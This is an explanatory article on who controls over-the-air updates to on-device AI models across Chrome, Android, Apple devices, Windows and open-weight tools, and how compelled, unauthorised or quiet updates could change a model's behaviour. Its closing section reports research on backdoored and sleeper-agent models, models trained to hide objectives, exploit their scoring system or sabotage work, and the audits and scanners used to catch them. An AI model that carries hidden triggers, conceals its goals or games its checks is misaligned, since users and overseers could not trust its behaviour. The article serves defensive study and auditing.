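# Who controls updates to on-device AI models, and how that control can be abused

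## On-device models and how they are updated

An on-device model is an AI model whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, are stored and run on the user's own phone, computer or vehicle. Most chatbots instead send the user's text to a company's servers, which compute the answer and send it back. On-device models keep private material on the device, work without a network connection and spare the developer a charge for every request. They also leave the vendor with millions of copies of its model on other people's hardware, which it will eventually want to replace. It does this with over-the-air updates, which arrive over a network through an update channel, meaning the servers, keys, software and decisions through which new code, weights or settings reach a device. Whoever controls that channel can change how a model behaves on someone else's machine, often without the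 owner noticing.

On Google's Pixel phones, a scam-detection model can follow a call as it happens and display a warning when the caller's speech resembles a common pattern of fraud. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, owners have to turn the feature on, and it never runs on calls with their contacts. Apple uses its own models to summarise notifications, among other jobs. Spam filtering needs much smaller models. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) counted 320 model files on a single virtual test device running iOS 26.1, a version of the iPhone's operating system. Some sort incoming texts into promotional and transactional messages, while others rank contacts or analyse photos. Apple ships and replaces these files itself, and other parts of the system treat their outputs as correct.

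The number of devices that run an on-device model depends on which models count. If small models like the spam filter count, practically every iPhone in use runs one. For language models, Google reported in *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026) that its small model, Gemini Nano, was available on over 140 million Android devices. *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025) gave a figure of "hundreds of millions of devices" for a group of products that includes the Chrome browser. The market research firm Counterpoint Research estimated that manufacturers had shipped over 500 million phones capable of generative AI by the third quarter of 2025, and projected a billion by the third quarter of 2026. But its research director, Tarun Pathak, pointed to a clear gap between phones that can run these features and phones whose owners regularly use them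 (*GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026*, 2026). Computers have followed, with macOS 27 putting a language model on every Mac that can run Apple's AI features (Simon, *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, 2026).

### Four parts that an update can replace

The behavior people attribute to "the model" comes from four parts, and a vendor can update each of them separately.

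The weights are by far the largest part. Apple's two current on-device models have 3 billion and 20 billion weights, and the Gemini Nano files in Chrome take up about 4 gigabytes, a size that Google confirmed to Android Authority. Chrome downloads every new version whole. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the weights can differ so much between versions that computing and applying only the differences would be slow. A person couldn't read those differences either, because comparing two versions yields an enormous list of changed numbers, none of which has a meaning by itself.

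An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a base model for one task. The common kind is called LoRA. Chen and Iyengar explain that Google uses adapters because a phone or laptop has no room for separate multi-billion-parameter models for summarising and chatting, so the features share one base model and each adds its own adapter. Chrome's proofreading feature works this way. Chrome checks for new base weights when the browser starts and for new adapters every day. A new adapter can run on an old base model, so a feature's behaviour can change overnight without any change to the multi-gigabyte base model.

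Settings and filter lists are smaller still, sometimes a single number or a few words. A spam filter typically produces a score, and a threshold determines what happens to the message. If a text scores 0.8 and the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the text is delivered instead of blocked, with no change in the model. Agyemang and colleagues found that Apple's message filter stores its threshold in a settings file. Filter lists act on words or topics. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) mentions an "overrides list" that the company can add terms to while it works on a lasting fix in later versions of the model.

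The setting of a guardrail (a check on what goes into a model or comes out of it) can determine whether a user sees an answer the model is able to give. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the developer of a snooker app described asking Apple's on-device model about the professional player Judd Trump. Under the default setting, the guardrail blocked the request as potentially sensitive or unsafe. Under a more permissive setting, the same model gave a factual answer. This is one person's report about a test version of iOS 27, and the block looks like an accident, presumably caused by the player's surname.

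The last part is the program that runs the model. On Android this is AICore, a system service that distributes Gemini Nano and updates it for every app that uses it. Google tells developers that AICore has built-in safety filters. A program like this prepares the text the model receives, loads the right adapter and passes on the output. A new version could add an instruction before every request or remove a filter without changing the weights. AICore changes often and with little explanation. jetstream.blog's *Google Pixel* recorded an update on 9 February 2026, four days after the previous one, and Google had not disclosed what the public or app makers should expect from it.

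These parts can be delivered separately. Agyemang and colleagues describe three delivery routes on Apple devices just for models: some models come with the operating system and change only when it does, some download on demand, and some arrive through A/B tests, which give different groups of users different variants so that Apple can compare them. Two iPhones running the same version of iOS may therefore have different models.

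### The path of one update

To improve a model that spots scam messages, a vendor's engineers adjust its weights, compress them to fit a phone's memory and package the result as a file, often in several variants for stronger and weaker hardware. They can then compute a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same result. Agyemang and colleagues used it to compare Apple's model files and found that all 22 files of one format in iPadOS 26.0.1 had the same hashes as their counterparts in iOS 26.0, so tablets and phones had received identical copies of those models. If two hashes had differed, the researchers would have learned that the files were different, but not whether one weight or the whole model had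 changed.

Someone at the vendor then tests the candidate and approves it for release; who has that authority varies between companies. The vendor holds a secret signing key, and each device carries a matching public key, which anyone may know. Signing software uses the secret key and the file's hash to produce a digital signature, a short piece of data sent with the update. When the update arrives, the device recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. If the file was altered in transit, the check fails and the device rejects the update. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file, but not that the file does what the vendor announced or that other users' devices received the same one.

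The vendor puts the signed file on its download servers, which devices reach in different ways. AICore, for example, has no direct internet connection and fetches its models through a companion app whose source code Google publishes.

The vendor then chooses which devices get the file. In a staged rollout, it offers a new version to a small share of devices, perhaps one in a hundred, watches for crashes and complaints, and widens the share if none appear. This limits how many phones a faulty update can disable. Vendors also launch features on one group of devices at a time. In November 2026, for example, Google extended a set of AI features to more phones, including the Pixel 10 and the Motorola Signature 27, as Thirumalai announced in *Gemini Intelligence* (2026). Chrome estimates the speed of a computer's graphics processor and downloads a larger or smaller Gemini Nano accordingly. A vendor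 can also ship a feature switched off and turn it on later, for everyone or for some, by changing a setting on its server, so the behaviour changes without new weights or code arriving that day.

Vendors have ordinary reasons to send different model versions to different devices. The same mechanism could also deliver a targeted update, which gives chosen devices a different version from the others. If two owners compare the hashes of their models and find a mismatch, the cause could be a test group, a hardware variant or an attack.

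Model updates are designed to install unobtrusively. Chrome keeps using the old model while the new one downloads in the background, then switches without downtime, starting with the next request. A website that uses the model cannot check which version is running, although the user can look it up on an internal page of the browser. Android phones keep the old model for up to three days after an update so that they can go back to it if the new one fails, according to Google's *About Android AICore*. After that the old copy is deleted, and an owner who wants to compare the two versions has to find someone who saved it. Models that are part of Apple's operating systems are stored on a signed, read-only part of the storage. The device verifies the seal on that storage every time it starts, but does not check the individual model files again when it uses them.

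### Why updates install themselves

Automatic updating takes a decision away from the device's owner, but there is a strong security case for it. The software around on-device models processes text messages, pictures and files from strangers, and a flaw in it may let an attacker in without the victim doing anything. When the vendor releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, so the days after a release are especially dangerous for anyone who has not installed it. Automatic installation shortens that period for nearly everyone, while a prompt that people can dismiss lengthens it. People who refuse the update altogether remain vulnerable.

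Models also need updates because they can get worse at their job without changing. Google's *Use Scam Detection* warns phone owners that "scammers constantly change their tactics", and a detector unchanged since 2025 would miss any newer tactics. People who distrust the updates can turn off Chrome's on-device AI in the settings, but they lose the protections that depend on it. Any safeguard against abuse of the update channel that delays or blocks updates also leaves people less protected against ordinary criminals, whom they face far more often than a tampered model.

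### Three routes to abuse

A harmful change can reach a device on the path from the vendor in three ways, which differ in who wants the change and who knows about it.

A compelled update is one that a vendor makes or sends because a government requires it. The vendor's own staff sign it with the real key, so it passes every check on the device. A filter list may be the easiest part to alter under such an order, because the software that reads the list can stay the same. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) examined this risk in a scanner that Apple proposed in August 2021 and later dropped without launching. The scanner would have searched photos on the device for known images of child sexual abuse, and Apple promised to include only files that several child-safety organisations had vouched for. *Bugs in our Pockets* accepted that this made misuse harder, but objected that the limit depends on Apple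 "being able and willing to enforce this policy". Apple's willingness would not be enough if a state required it to accept the state's own list.

An intruder or an insider can make the change without authority. Signatures give partial protection against this. If someone breaks into the download servers and replaces a file, devices will reject it. But someone who steals the signing key, or alters a file before the vendor signs it, can produce an update that devices accept as genuine. Agyemang and colleagues exclude these cases from their study by treating Apple's firmware and signed files as authentic and leaving out malicious insiders. That is a sensible limit for research on the models themselves, but it means their results don't show how well Apple's channel would withstand such an attack.

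A vendor can also choose to change a model without telling its customers, even when no law compels the change and no key has gone missing. It may prefer that they not know, or may not think the change worth announcing. Harmless versions of this are common. Chrome had been downloading AI models to desktop computers in the background since 2024, according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*, but Google issued its clarification only after reports that the browser might quietly take up to 4 gigabytes. The company had described the feature to developers, and there is no sign that the model did anything improper. Ordinary users noticed the model because the file was large, and a replacement of the same size with different behaviour would have taken up no extra space to alert them.

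## Who decides, signs and delivers the updates

Platforms differ in how easily an owner could notice or stop a quiet replacement of a model. Google, Apple and Microsoft have each partly explained how their model updates work, mostly in help pages and developer guides. These documents are fairly detailed about what happens on the device, but contain almost nothing about how a company decides that a new model is ready or which employees can order its release.

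### Chrome

In Chrome, a website can start the download of Gemini Nano. The browser gives websites built-in AI functions, such as summarising text, and the first time any site calls one that needs the model, Chrome tests the computer and begins the download. According to Google, a computer with a fast graphics processor might get a variant with 4 billion weights and a slower one a variant with 2 billion. A computer with weak graphics can still get a model if it meets separate requirements for running one on its main processor. The computer also needs an unmetered connection and enough free space. Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026) puts the requirement at about 20 gigabytes, five times the size of the installed model.

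Closing the tab that triggered the download does not stop it. If the user quits the browser, Chrome resumes the download at the next start, as long as that comes within 30 days. A site can also trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available, if it does so soon after a new browser profile first starts and Chrome's own scam detection, which uses Gemini Nano, is active. A person can therefore end up with the model without having chosen an AI feature. According to the text of Chrome's policy for administrators, which a user quoted in *The LLM has suddenly become unavailable* (Li, 2026), Chrome downloads the model automatically unless an organisation forbids it.

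Google's guide does not explain who signs the file, but the source code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, gives a good indication. Chromium's *Component Updater* describes a system that replaces parts of the browser without updating the whole browser. Chromium's list of installers includes one for an on-device model, so Gemini Nano is very likely delivered this way. Each part arrives as a signed archive. Its installer, which is already in the browser, refers to the hash of one public key, which ties the part to whoever holds the matching signing key. For Gemini Nano, that is presumably Google, which has internal instructions for employees on creating such keys.

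Anyone can read the part of Chrome's update code that runs on their own computer. Google's servers tell each browser which version is the latest, and Google keeps the instructions for setting up those servers internal. An outsider can therefore study how Chrome installs a model, but not how Google chooses which model to offer or whether it offers every browser the same one.

In its normal configuration, Chrome's component updater waits six minutes after the browser starts before checking for updates, then pauses between one update and the next. Chrome skips the initial check for free disk space if the model is already installed. Every new base model needs a new set of adapters, so a base update replaces both. A request that is running when Chrome switches models may fail, which for most people would be the only visible sign of the change.

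In *Chrome Built-in AI version control* (Ellis, 2025), a discussion on a Google mailing list for developers, Jeremy Ellis asked whether he could choose a version of Chrome's model, as he can with a machine-learning library. His teaching site still loads a version of that library from about five years earlier, and it still works. Thomas Steiner, who works in developer relations at Google, replied that there was no way to keep using an older version of the model. "As a user, you won't know when an update has happened", he wrote, adding that Google deliberately hides the model's version from websites. He did not give a reason for hiding it, but privacy is a plausible one, since websites can combine small technical details to recognise a returning visitor.

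Chrome shows users the model's version on an internal page, chrome://on-device-internals. In *where is the Optimization Guide On Device Model component?* (Leung, 2025), one user reported seeing the name "v3Nano" and the version "2025.06.30.1229", which looks like a date and time. Users who wrote down an earlier version number can tell from the new one that the model has changed, but not what changed.

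A switch in Chrome's settings has made it easier to refuse the model altogether. It removes on-device AI models and stops Chrome from reinstalling them. Google began rolling it out in February 2026, but Android Authority found that some users still did not have it that spring, when the unannounced download became a public dispute. Deleting the file by hand is not a reliable way to refuse the model, because Chrome may download it again. Organisations can use an administrators' policy that blocks the download and deletes any model already there. Neither the switch nor the policy lets anyone postpone a particular update, so users must either accept the newest model or go without one.

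Chrome also deletes models automatically when free disk space falls below a threshold, or when the user has gone 30 days without meeting Chrome's conditions, which may include using the AI functions. It can delete a model in the middle of a session. Chrome downloads the model again only when a website calls one of the functions, and it may well get a newer version.

### Android phones

AICore supplies the same copy of Gemini Nano to every app that uses it, so one update can change features in all of them at once. Google lists the keyboard's suggested replies and the image descriptions that the TalkBack app reads to visually impaired people among the features that depend on the model. The developers of other apps that rely on AICore have no more say over the timing of updates than the phone's owner does.

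AICore's lack of a direct internet connection is part of Private Compute Core, a privacy design Google introduced in 2021. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) gives the example of a keyboard that suggests replies, which requires software to read the conversation. That software runs in an isolated area and communicates with Gemini Nano on the keyboard's behalf, so the keyboard app never gets direct access to the messages. AICore can exchange data only with a short list of other system programs. The companion app that fetches its models is called Private Compute Services.

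These rules make it hard for private text to leak out of the phone through AICore, but they do much less to control what enters the phone. A model with altered behaviour could arrive through the companion app without breaking any of these rules, because it would not need to send data out. However, the companion app's Protected Download feature checks some files against a public log.

Changing the list of programs that AICore may communicate with requires a full update of the Android operating system. On phones that Google does not make, the manufacturer usually delivers those updates, so Google would need the manufacturer's cooperation to loosen this restriction. Google has not described any similar requirement for changing the model's weights.

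Some of the model's safety behaviour also depends on adapters. Zhang and Couque explain that when Google trains an adapter for a particular app, it includes safety examples suited to that app's purpose. A new adapter could therefore change how cautious the same base model is in one app only, and someone who compared just the base weights would miss the change.

Google's help page on AICore mentions updates mainly to explain why a phone may suddenly have less free storage. The phone can automatically return to the old model if the new one "encounters an error", but the page mentions no button for owners to do this themselves. A model that runs smoothly but gives different answers than before probably would not count as an error. The page also does not explain how often AICore checks for a new model, where owners can see the version, or how to decline one. Android accepts a new version of an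 app only if its signature matches that of the installed one, which protects the AICore program. Google's public descriptions of AICore do not name the key that protects the much larger model files it downloads afterwards.

### iPhones, iPads and Macs

Apple ties its main language model to the operating system, so a new version normally arrives when the owner installs a system update. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions so far: one for releases 26.0 to 26.3 of its operating systems, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. Apple also announces the changes, at least to developers. In the February 2026 entry of *Foundation Models updates*, Apple describes the 26.4 model as better at following instructions and using tools, with new guardrails that should block harmless material less often. In the June 2026 entry, it promises that the version 27 model will follow instructions more accurately.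 Both times, Apple warns developers to test their apps, because the model changes when a user updates the system.

Apple's *Secure software updates* explains that Apple signs the operating system separately for each device. Before updating, a device sends an Apple authorisation server hashes of the parts to be installed, its chip's unique number, and a random number that it will not use again. The server compares the hashes with those of the versions Apple currently permits. If they match, it adds the chip's number and signs the result. When the device next starts, it checks that the signature came from Apple and covers both this software and this chip, so an authorisation copied from another phone would fail. The random number prevents an attacker from recording one of the server's replies and reusing it later.

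Apple can stop signing an old version at any time, after which iPhones, iPads and Macs set to "Full Security" can no longer install it. Apple does this to keep attackers from reinstalling a version with a known flaw, which is a real danger. But it also means that owners who updated to 26.4 and preferred the model in 26.3 cannot go back once Apple stops signing 26.3. They could have declined 26.4, but then they would have gone without its security fixes.

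The procedure also lets Apple's server identify the device before it replies. In principle, a company with such a server could authorise a version for only one phone. Apple describes the chip number as a protection against copying, and nothing in its description suggests that it has ever used the number to give anyone different software. The ability matters mainly because a government might order Apple to use it.

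Some of the language model's files are downloaded separately from the system update. Apple warns that its AI features may use extra storage during and shortly after an update, while the device downloads new models and removes old ones. In *Foundation Model tool calling giving system error in iOS27 beta 5*, a developer reported an error on a test version of iOS 27, and the reply on Apple's forum suggested that the phone had updated its operating system but had not finished downloading or installing the model. This resembles the on-demand route that Agyemang and colleagues call MobileAsset. Files delivered by MobileAsset are kept outside the sealed part of the storage, so the startup check of the seal does not cover them.

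Apple's description of the authorisation server does not cover MobileAsset downloads. Its examples of what the server checks are the program that starts the device, the core of the operating system and the system image. Some other protection must apply to MobileAsset downloads, but Agyemang and colleagues did not examine the interception of these downloads, so their study does not show how strong that protection is.

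Apple's smaller models follow a looser schedule. Their test variants, which Apple packages as TrialAssets, do not depend on system updates, so a phone could get a different variant between releases. Apple's published list of three versions covers only the language model.

A model can also change without an update. Apple's machine-learning software lets a model keep training on the device if its developer has marked it as updatable, and Agyemang and colleagues found this marking on eleven of the model packages Apple ships. Two phones that received identical files could eventually hold different weights without anyone at Apple deciding to change them.

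Until version 27 of Apple's operating systems, everyone on the same release had the same language model. In *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, a designer at Apple told developers to plan for different models on different hardware. The more powerful model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, runs on devices such as the iPhone 17 Pro and on Macs with an M3 chip or later and at least 12 gigabytes of memory. The rest use AFM 3 Core. Owners now need to know both their system version and their class of hardware to tell which model they have. An app can find out through Apple's software which variant it is using, which is harder for a website in Chrome.

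App developers have little control over Apple's base model, even when they adapt it to their own purposes. In 2025 Apple released a toolkit for training adapters, each about 160 megabytes. Developers needed Apple's permission to ship an adapter in an app, and had to host it on a server so that each user could download the right version. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* warns that an adapter works only with the model version it was made for. Developers therefore had to retrain their adapters for each new base model, including one that Apple introduced during testing, before the final release of version 26. The toolkit's last version does not work with version 27. When a developer asked for its successor in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, Apple's staff answered that they no longer supported adapters. A company that had built a feature on its own adapter had to rebuild the feature another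 way or lose it for every customer who updated.

Most app developers control only the prompt, the written instruction sent to the model with each request. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to record how the old model responds before they update, because Apple provides the older model only as part of its beta programme. They can then write a different prompt for each version. Apple also suggests keeping prompts on the developer's own server, where the developer can change them faster and try a new one on a small group of people first. This adds an update channel that Apple does not run. A developer could change an app's answers by editing the prompt on the server, without any change to the phone or the model.

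Whether an owner can refuse the model is less clear than it used to be. UW–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence*, a university help page from August 2026, explains that switching off Apple Intelligence, the company's name for its AI features, deletes the models from the device. The evidence conflicts for iOS and macOS 27. Manual do Usuário's *Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27* reported that the first test version had no such switch. In *Foundation Models as part of OS*, an Apple designer told developers in June 2026 that users could still turn the features off in the settings, so apps should keep checking whether the model was there. Test versions often differ from the finished product, so the report about the first one is weak evidence about the iOS 27 people now use. Apple's guide to the release describes the new AI features as "automatically available"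 once the owner updates.

Organisations that manage their employees' devices can turn off individual features, as an Apple product manager explained in *Apple Intelligence Management*. They cannot set Apple's software to allow only the features that run on the device, so a company that wants to keep its documents off outside servers has to find and turn off each feature that uses them.

### Windows

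Microsoft treats on-device models as parts of Windows that it can replace individually. On Copilot+ PCs, which have a processor built for AI, these models include Phi Silica, a small language model, and others that process images or help with search. Microsoft calls them AI components, signs the packages, and delivers them through Windows Update, which also delivers security fixes. Windows checks for updates about once a day and installs these components automatically. A computer generally needs the latest monthly Windows update before it can install a new component, so delaying the monthly update also delays the component.

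Of the three companies, Microsoft publishes the most regular record of its updates. Each update to its AI components has its own version number and support article, with separate packages for computers with Intel, AMD and Qualcomm processors. Owners can compare this release history with the update history in their Windows settings to establish that a computer received a given version on a given day, which is more than Google offers for AICore.

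Beyond the number, the articles typically contain only a statement that the update "includes improvements" to the component, which could mean anything from a faster model to one that refuses more topics. Owners can pause Windows updates for a limited time, but that pauses security fixes too. The articles do not include instructions for returning to an earlier model.

Microsoft's browser, Edge, receives models through a separate channel built on the same Chromium code as Chrome. Edge downloads its local model automatically by default, but an administrator can forbid this with a policy that Microsoft documents under the same name as Chrome's. Turning off all component updates also stops the download, but the component updater also replaces many other parts of the browser. A Windows computer with both browsers can therefore receive models through three channels, and turning off one leaves the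 other two running.

### Open-weight models

Some AI developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and people run these open-weight models on their own computers with free programs such as Ollama. The weights on the disk stay the same until the user, or a program acting for the user, downloads others. Nobody can withdraw a copy remotely, and a user who has kept the file for last year's model can go back to it.

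The weak point is that users normally request a model by a name and a tag, a short label such as "latest" that the publisher can point at new weights at any time. The same command may therefore download different files in March and June. Similarly, the download tools for Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, fetch the current contents of a model's page by default, and the publisher can edit that page.

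Both services offer a way around this. Ollama lists a model's files by their SHA-256 hashes, and Hugging Face gives each saved state of a page a fixed identifier. A user who records the hash or identifier can later confirm that nothing has changed, or request the same files from Hugging Face. Programmers call this pinning. Pinning needs to cover the small files as well as the weights, because a change to the template that formats a user's text for the model, or to a default instruction, can alter the answers just as an update to AICore can.

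Pinning shows that a file is the same as before, but not that it was trustworthy to begin with. Many publishers do not sign their weights. Their users rely on the website's security and on a hash that often comes from the same page as the file, so an intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash too. A company that signs its updates protects customers against this better than most open-weight publishers do, but its customers can't choose which version they run.

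The program that runs a model has its own updates. Ollama's desktop application, for instance, downloads them automatically, so its behaviour can change even when the model is pinned. Users who avoid those updates to keep behaviour consistent have to watch for security flaws themselves.

Since June 2026, Apple's developer tools have let apps use language models other than Apple's, including ones that run on the device, through the same programming interface. A developer who needs the same behaviour in every release can supply the model with the app. The app then no longer depends on Apple's update schedule, but its users depend on the developer instead.

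### The platforms compared

Apple and Google have made opposite choices about how closely to tie a model to the rest of the software, and each choice has a drawback for the owner. Apple releases few versions of its language model and announces the changes, but an owner who refuses a new version also misses the security fixes in the same release. Google can replace Chrome's model at any time without updating the browser, so it should be able to let people keep an older model and still get security fixes, but Chrome doesn't offer that option. The obstacle is Google's policy, since Chrome already keeps running the old model while the new one downloads.

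A vendor would have some reason to resist keeping old models available, because it would have to test and fix every version still in use, and apps would have to work with all of them. Apple's instructions to developers show that three versions already require considerable work. These are reasons to limit how long an old model remains available, but they do not explain why an owner should be unable to find out that the model has changed.

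| | Chrome | Android AICore | Apple's language model | Windows AI components | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What starts an update** | A website's request starts the first download; later ones are automatic | AICore, automatically | A system update | Windows Update, automatically | The user |
| **Who signs** | Presumably Google | Google signs the program; it does not name the key for the models | Apple, separately for each device (operating system) | Microsoft | Often nobody; a hash identifies the file |
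| **How often it checks** | At browser start; daily for adapters | Not published | New versions so far in 26.4 and 27.0 | About once a day | Only when the user or a program asks |
| **Can the user see the version?** | Yes, on an internal page; websites cannot | Google's help page describes no way | Indirectly, from the system version and the hardware | Yes, in the update history | Yes, from the hash |
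| **Can the user refuse?** | Yes, by switching off on-device AI | Google's help page describes no way | By declining the system update; evidence on an off switch in version 27 conflicts | Only by pausing Windows updates for a time | Yes |
| **Can the user delay?** | No | Google's help page describes no way | Yes, along with security fixes | For a limited time, along with security fixes | Yes, indefinitely |
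| **Can the user go back?** | No | No; the phone can do so itself for up to three days | Only while Apple still signs the old release | Microsoft's release notes give no steps | Yes, with a saved copy or a fixed identifier |

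## What a changed model can hide

Even if owners can see that a model has changed, they cannot tell from its version number what the new one does differently. Someone has to examine the model itself to find out, and harmful changes are harder to spot in a model than in ordinary software.

### Why nobody can read the change

If someone changes an ordinary program to copy every incoming message to a stranger's server, a reviewer who compares the old and new source code can find the added line and work out its purpose. Without the source code this takes longer, but analysts can still reconstruct much of the program's logic from the file on the device. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampering with the code around a model as a familiar problem of this kind, which malware scanners already address. A reviewer can learn much less from a model's weights.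 A language model has billions of these numbers, each plays a small part in many unrelated answers, and a rule such as "give worse advice on this topic" does not appear as a separate line that a reviewer could find.

Comparing a model's old and new weights reveals little about the intent behind an update, because an honest update also changes most of them. Finding only a few differences doesn't show that the update is safe either. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used adapters, which are small sets of added weights, to give a language model hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

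### What random testing can find

Testers who cannot read the weights can still send the model prompts and check its answers, but they can easily miss rare behaviour. If an updated model behaves badly on a fraction *q* of prompts, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* independent random prompts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a rate of one in a million, 100,000 prompts give a chance of about 10%, and a 95% chance requires about 3 million. Users would encounter the behaviour much sooner. If each of the 140 million Android devices with Gemini Nano handled one request a day, it would appear about 140 times a day, scattered among people who mostly wouldn't recognise it.

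Even this calculation favours the tester, because it assumes that the test prompts resemble real use and that the tester recognises the bad answer on sight. It also leaves the condition to chance, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose a condition that ordinary text almost never meets. If only one prompt in a trillion met it, the same 100,000 tests would together have about a one in ten million chance of success.

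### Backdoors that no test can find

Cleverer testing can work better than random prompts, but in some cases it provably fails. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories as a spam filter does. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest firm could deliver an accurate model but keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly. The bank would want to test for this before using the model.

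A bank that can only submit applications to a loan model and read the decisions cannot detect a backdoor in it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient method, without the key, finds even one input on which the original and backdoored versions give different outputs. Collecting examples of applications altered to trigger the backdoor would not let the bank produce new ones. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, and update channels rely on the same assumption. A device owner who can only see which texts a spam filter blocks is in much the same position as the bank.

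A bank that can inspect the model's weights and training data is better off, but not always. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even a bank with this access cannot efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one for two simple types of model: those trained with a method called random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, for which nobody knows a fast solution, are hard to solve.

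The second proof does not cover language models, which have many layers and are trained differently. Neither proof shows that any vendor has shipped such a backdoor, or that cruder hidden behaviour would escape detection. Both apply to a tester who has only the finished model. Someone who could verify every step of the training might rule the backdoor out, but Goldwasser and colleagues consider this much harder when the outside firm supplies both the expertise and the computers, as a phone maker that trains its own model does.

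*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves a limit on a common kind of backdoor, one that enters a model only through the labels on its training examples. If an attacker can teach a model to recognise the hidden condition that triggers the backdoor, a defender with the same number of examples can repeat the training and obtain a model that recognises it too. The attacker therefore cannot protect the backdoor by choosing a condition too complex for the defender to learn, because the attacker could not teach it to the model either. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no set-up in which a backdoor worked but the defender could not learn to recognise its condition.

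The defender in this proof needs the full weights and examples that meet the attacker's condition, so someone must already have noticed the behaviour. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as a vendor or an insider with access to the finished model can. The proof is therefore more useful against an outsider who slips bad examples into the training data than against whoever controls the update channel.

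### Searching for hidden behaviour

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, to misbehave under a chosen condition and be helpful otherwise. Some repeated a hostile phrase, while others wrote code with security flaws. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the usual kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. One kind, which trains a model on prompts meant to provoke bad answers, made the behaviour harder to detect.

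*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports an attempt to replicate this result with two of Meta's Llama models, of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Whether later training removed the hidden behaviour depended on the model and on how the behaviour had been put there, and some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original study. So when a vendor builds each version on the last, neither the vendor nor an insider who planted a hidden behaviour earlier can be sure whether routine training will remove it.

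After studying how to remove hidden behaviour, Anthropic studied how to find it in 2025. One group of researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that this was its objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

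Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played it many times. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and using tools to read the model's internal activity were key to these successes. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the figures may overstate their ability.

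*AuditBench* tested the method more broadly. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would rarely admit to. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which gave the model many different openings of raw text to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity did worse than the best tool, although they helped on some models.

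The results behind these averages varied widely. Chat was enough to find flattery, which shows up in ordinary answers, but it rarely exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. On the versions with the most resistant training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models from 2025, so stronger agents would probably do better. On the other hand, the investigator had ten guesses, which is a lenient standard for accusing a vendor of tampering.

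A vendor can run such checks before it signs a release. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports a trial of Anthropic's own procedure on five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent tested the models, and a human auditor then identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's overall results singled out only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations had flagged the other two, but averages and summaries over thousands of conversations obscured that evidence. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the trial shows that the procedure can catch careless tampering, but not how well it would work against a careful insider.

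Microsoft's scanner works from the model's files and doesn't require a guess about what the hidden behaviour might be. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the behaviour, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out recurring fragments, and measures whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers and internal activity. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on language models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, a range that includes the smaller of Apple's two on-device models. Where the hidden behaviour was a fixed response, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models. On a harder task, in which the models wrote insecure code, it found five of six.

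Microsoft's backdoor scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss other types. It would be poorly suited to detecting a model that gave slightly worse advice on one subject.

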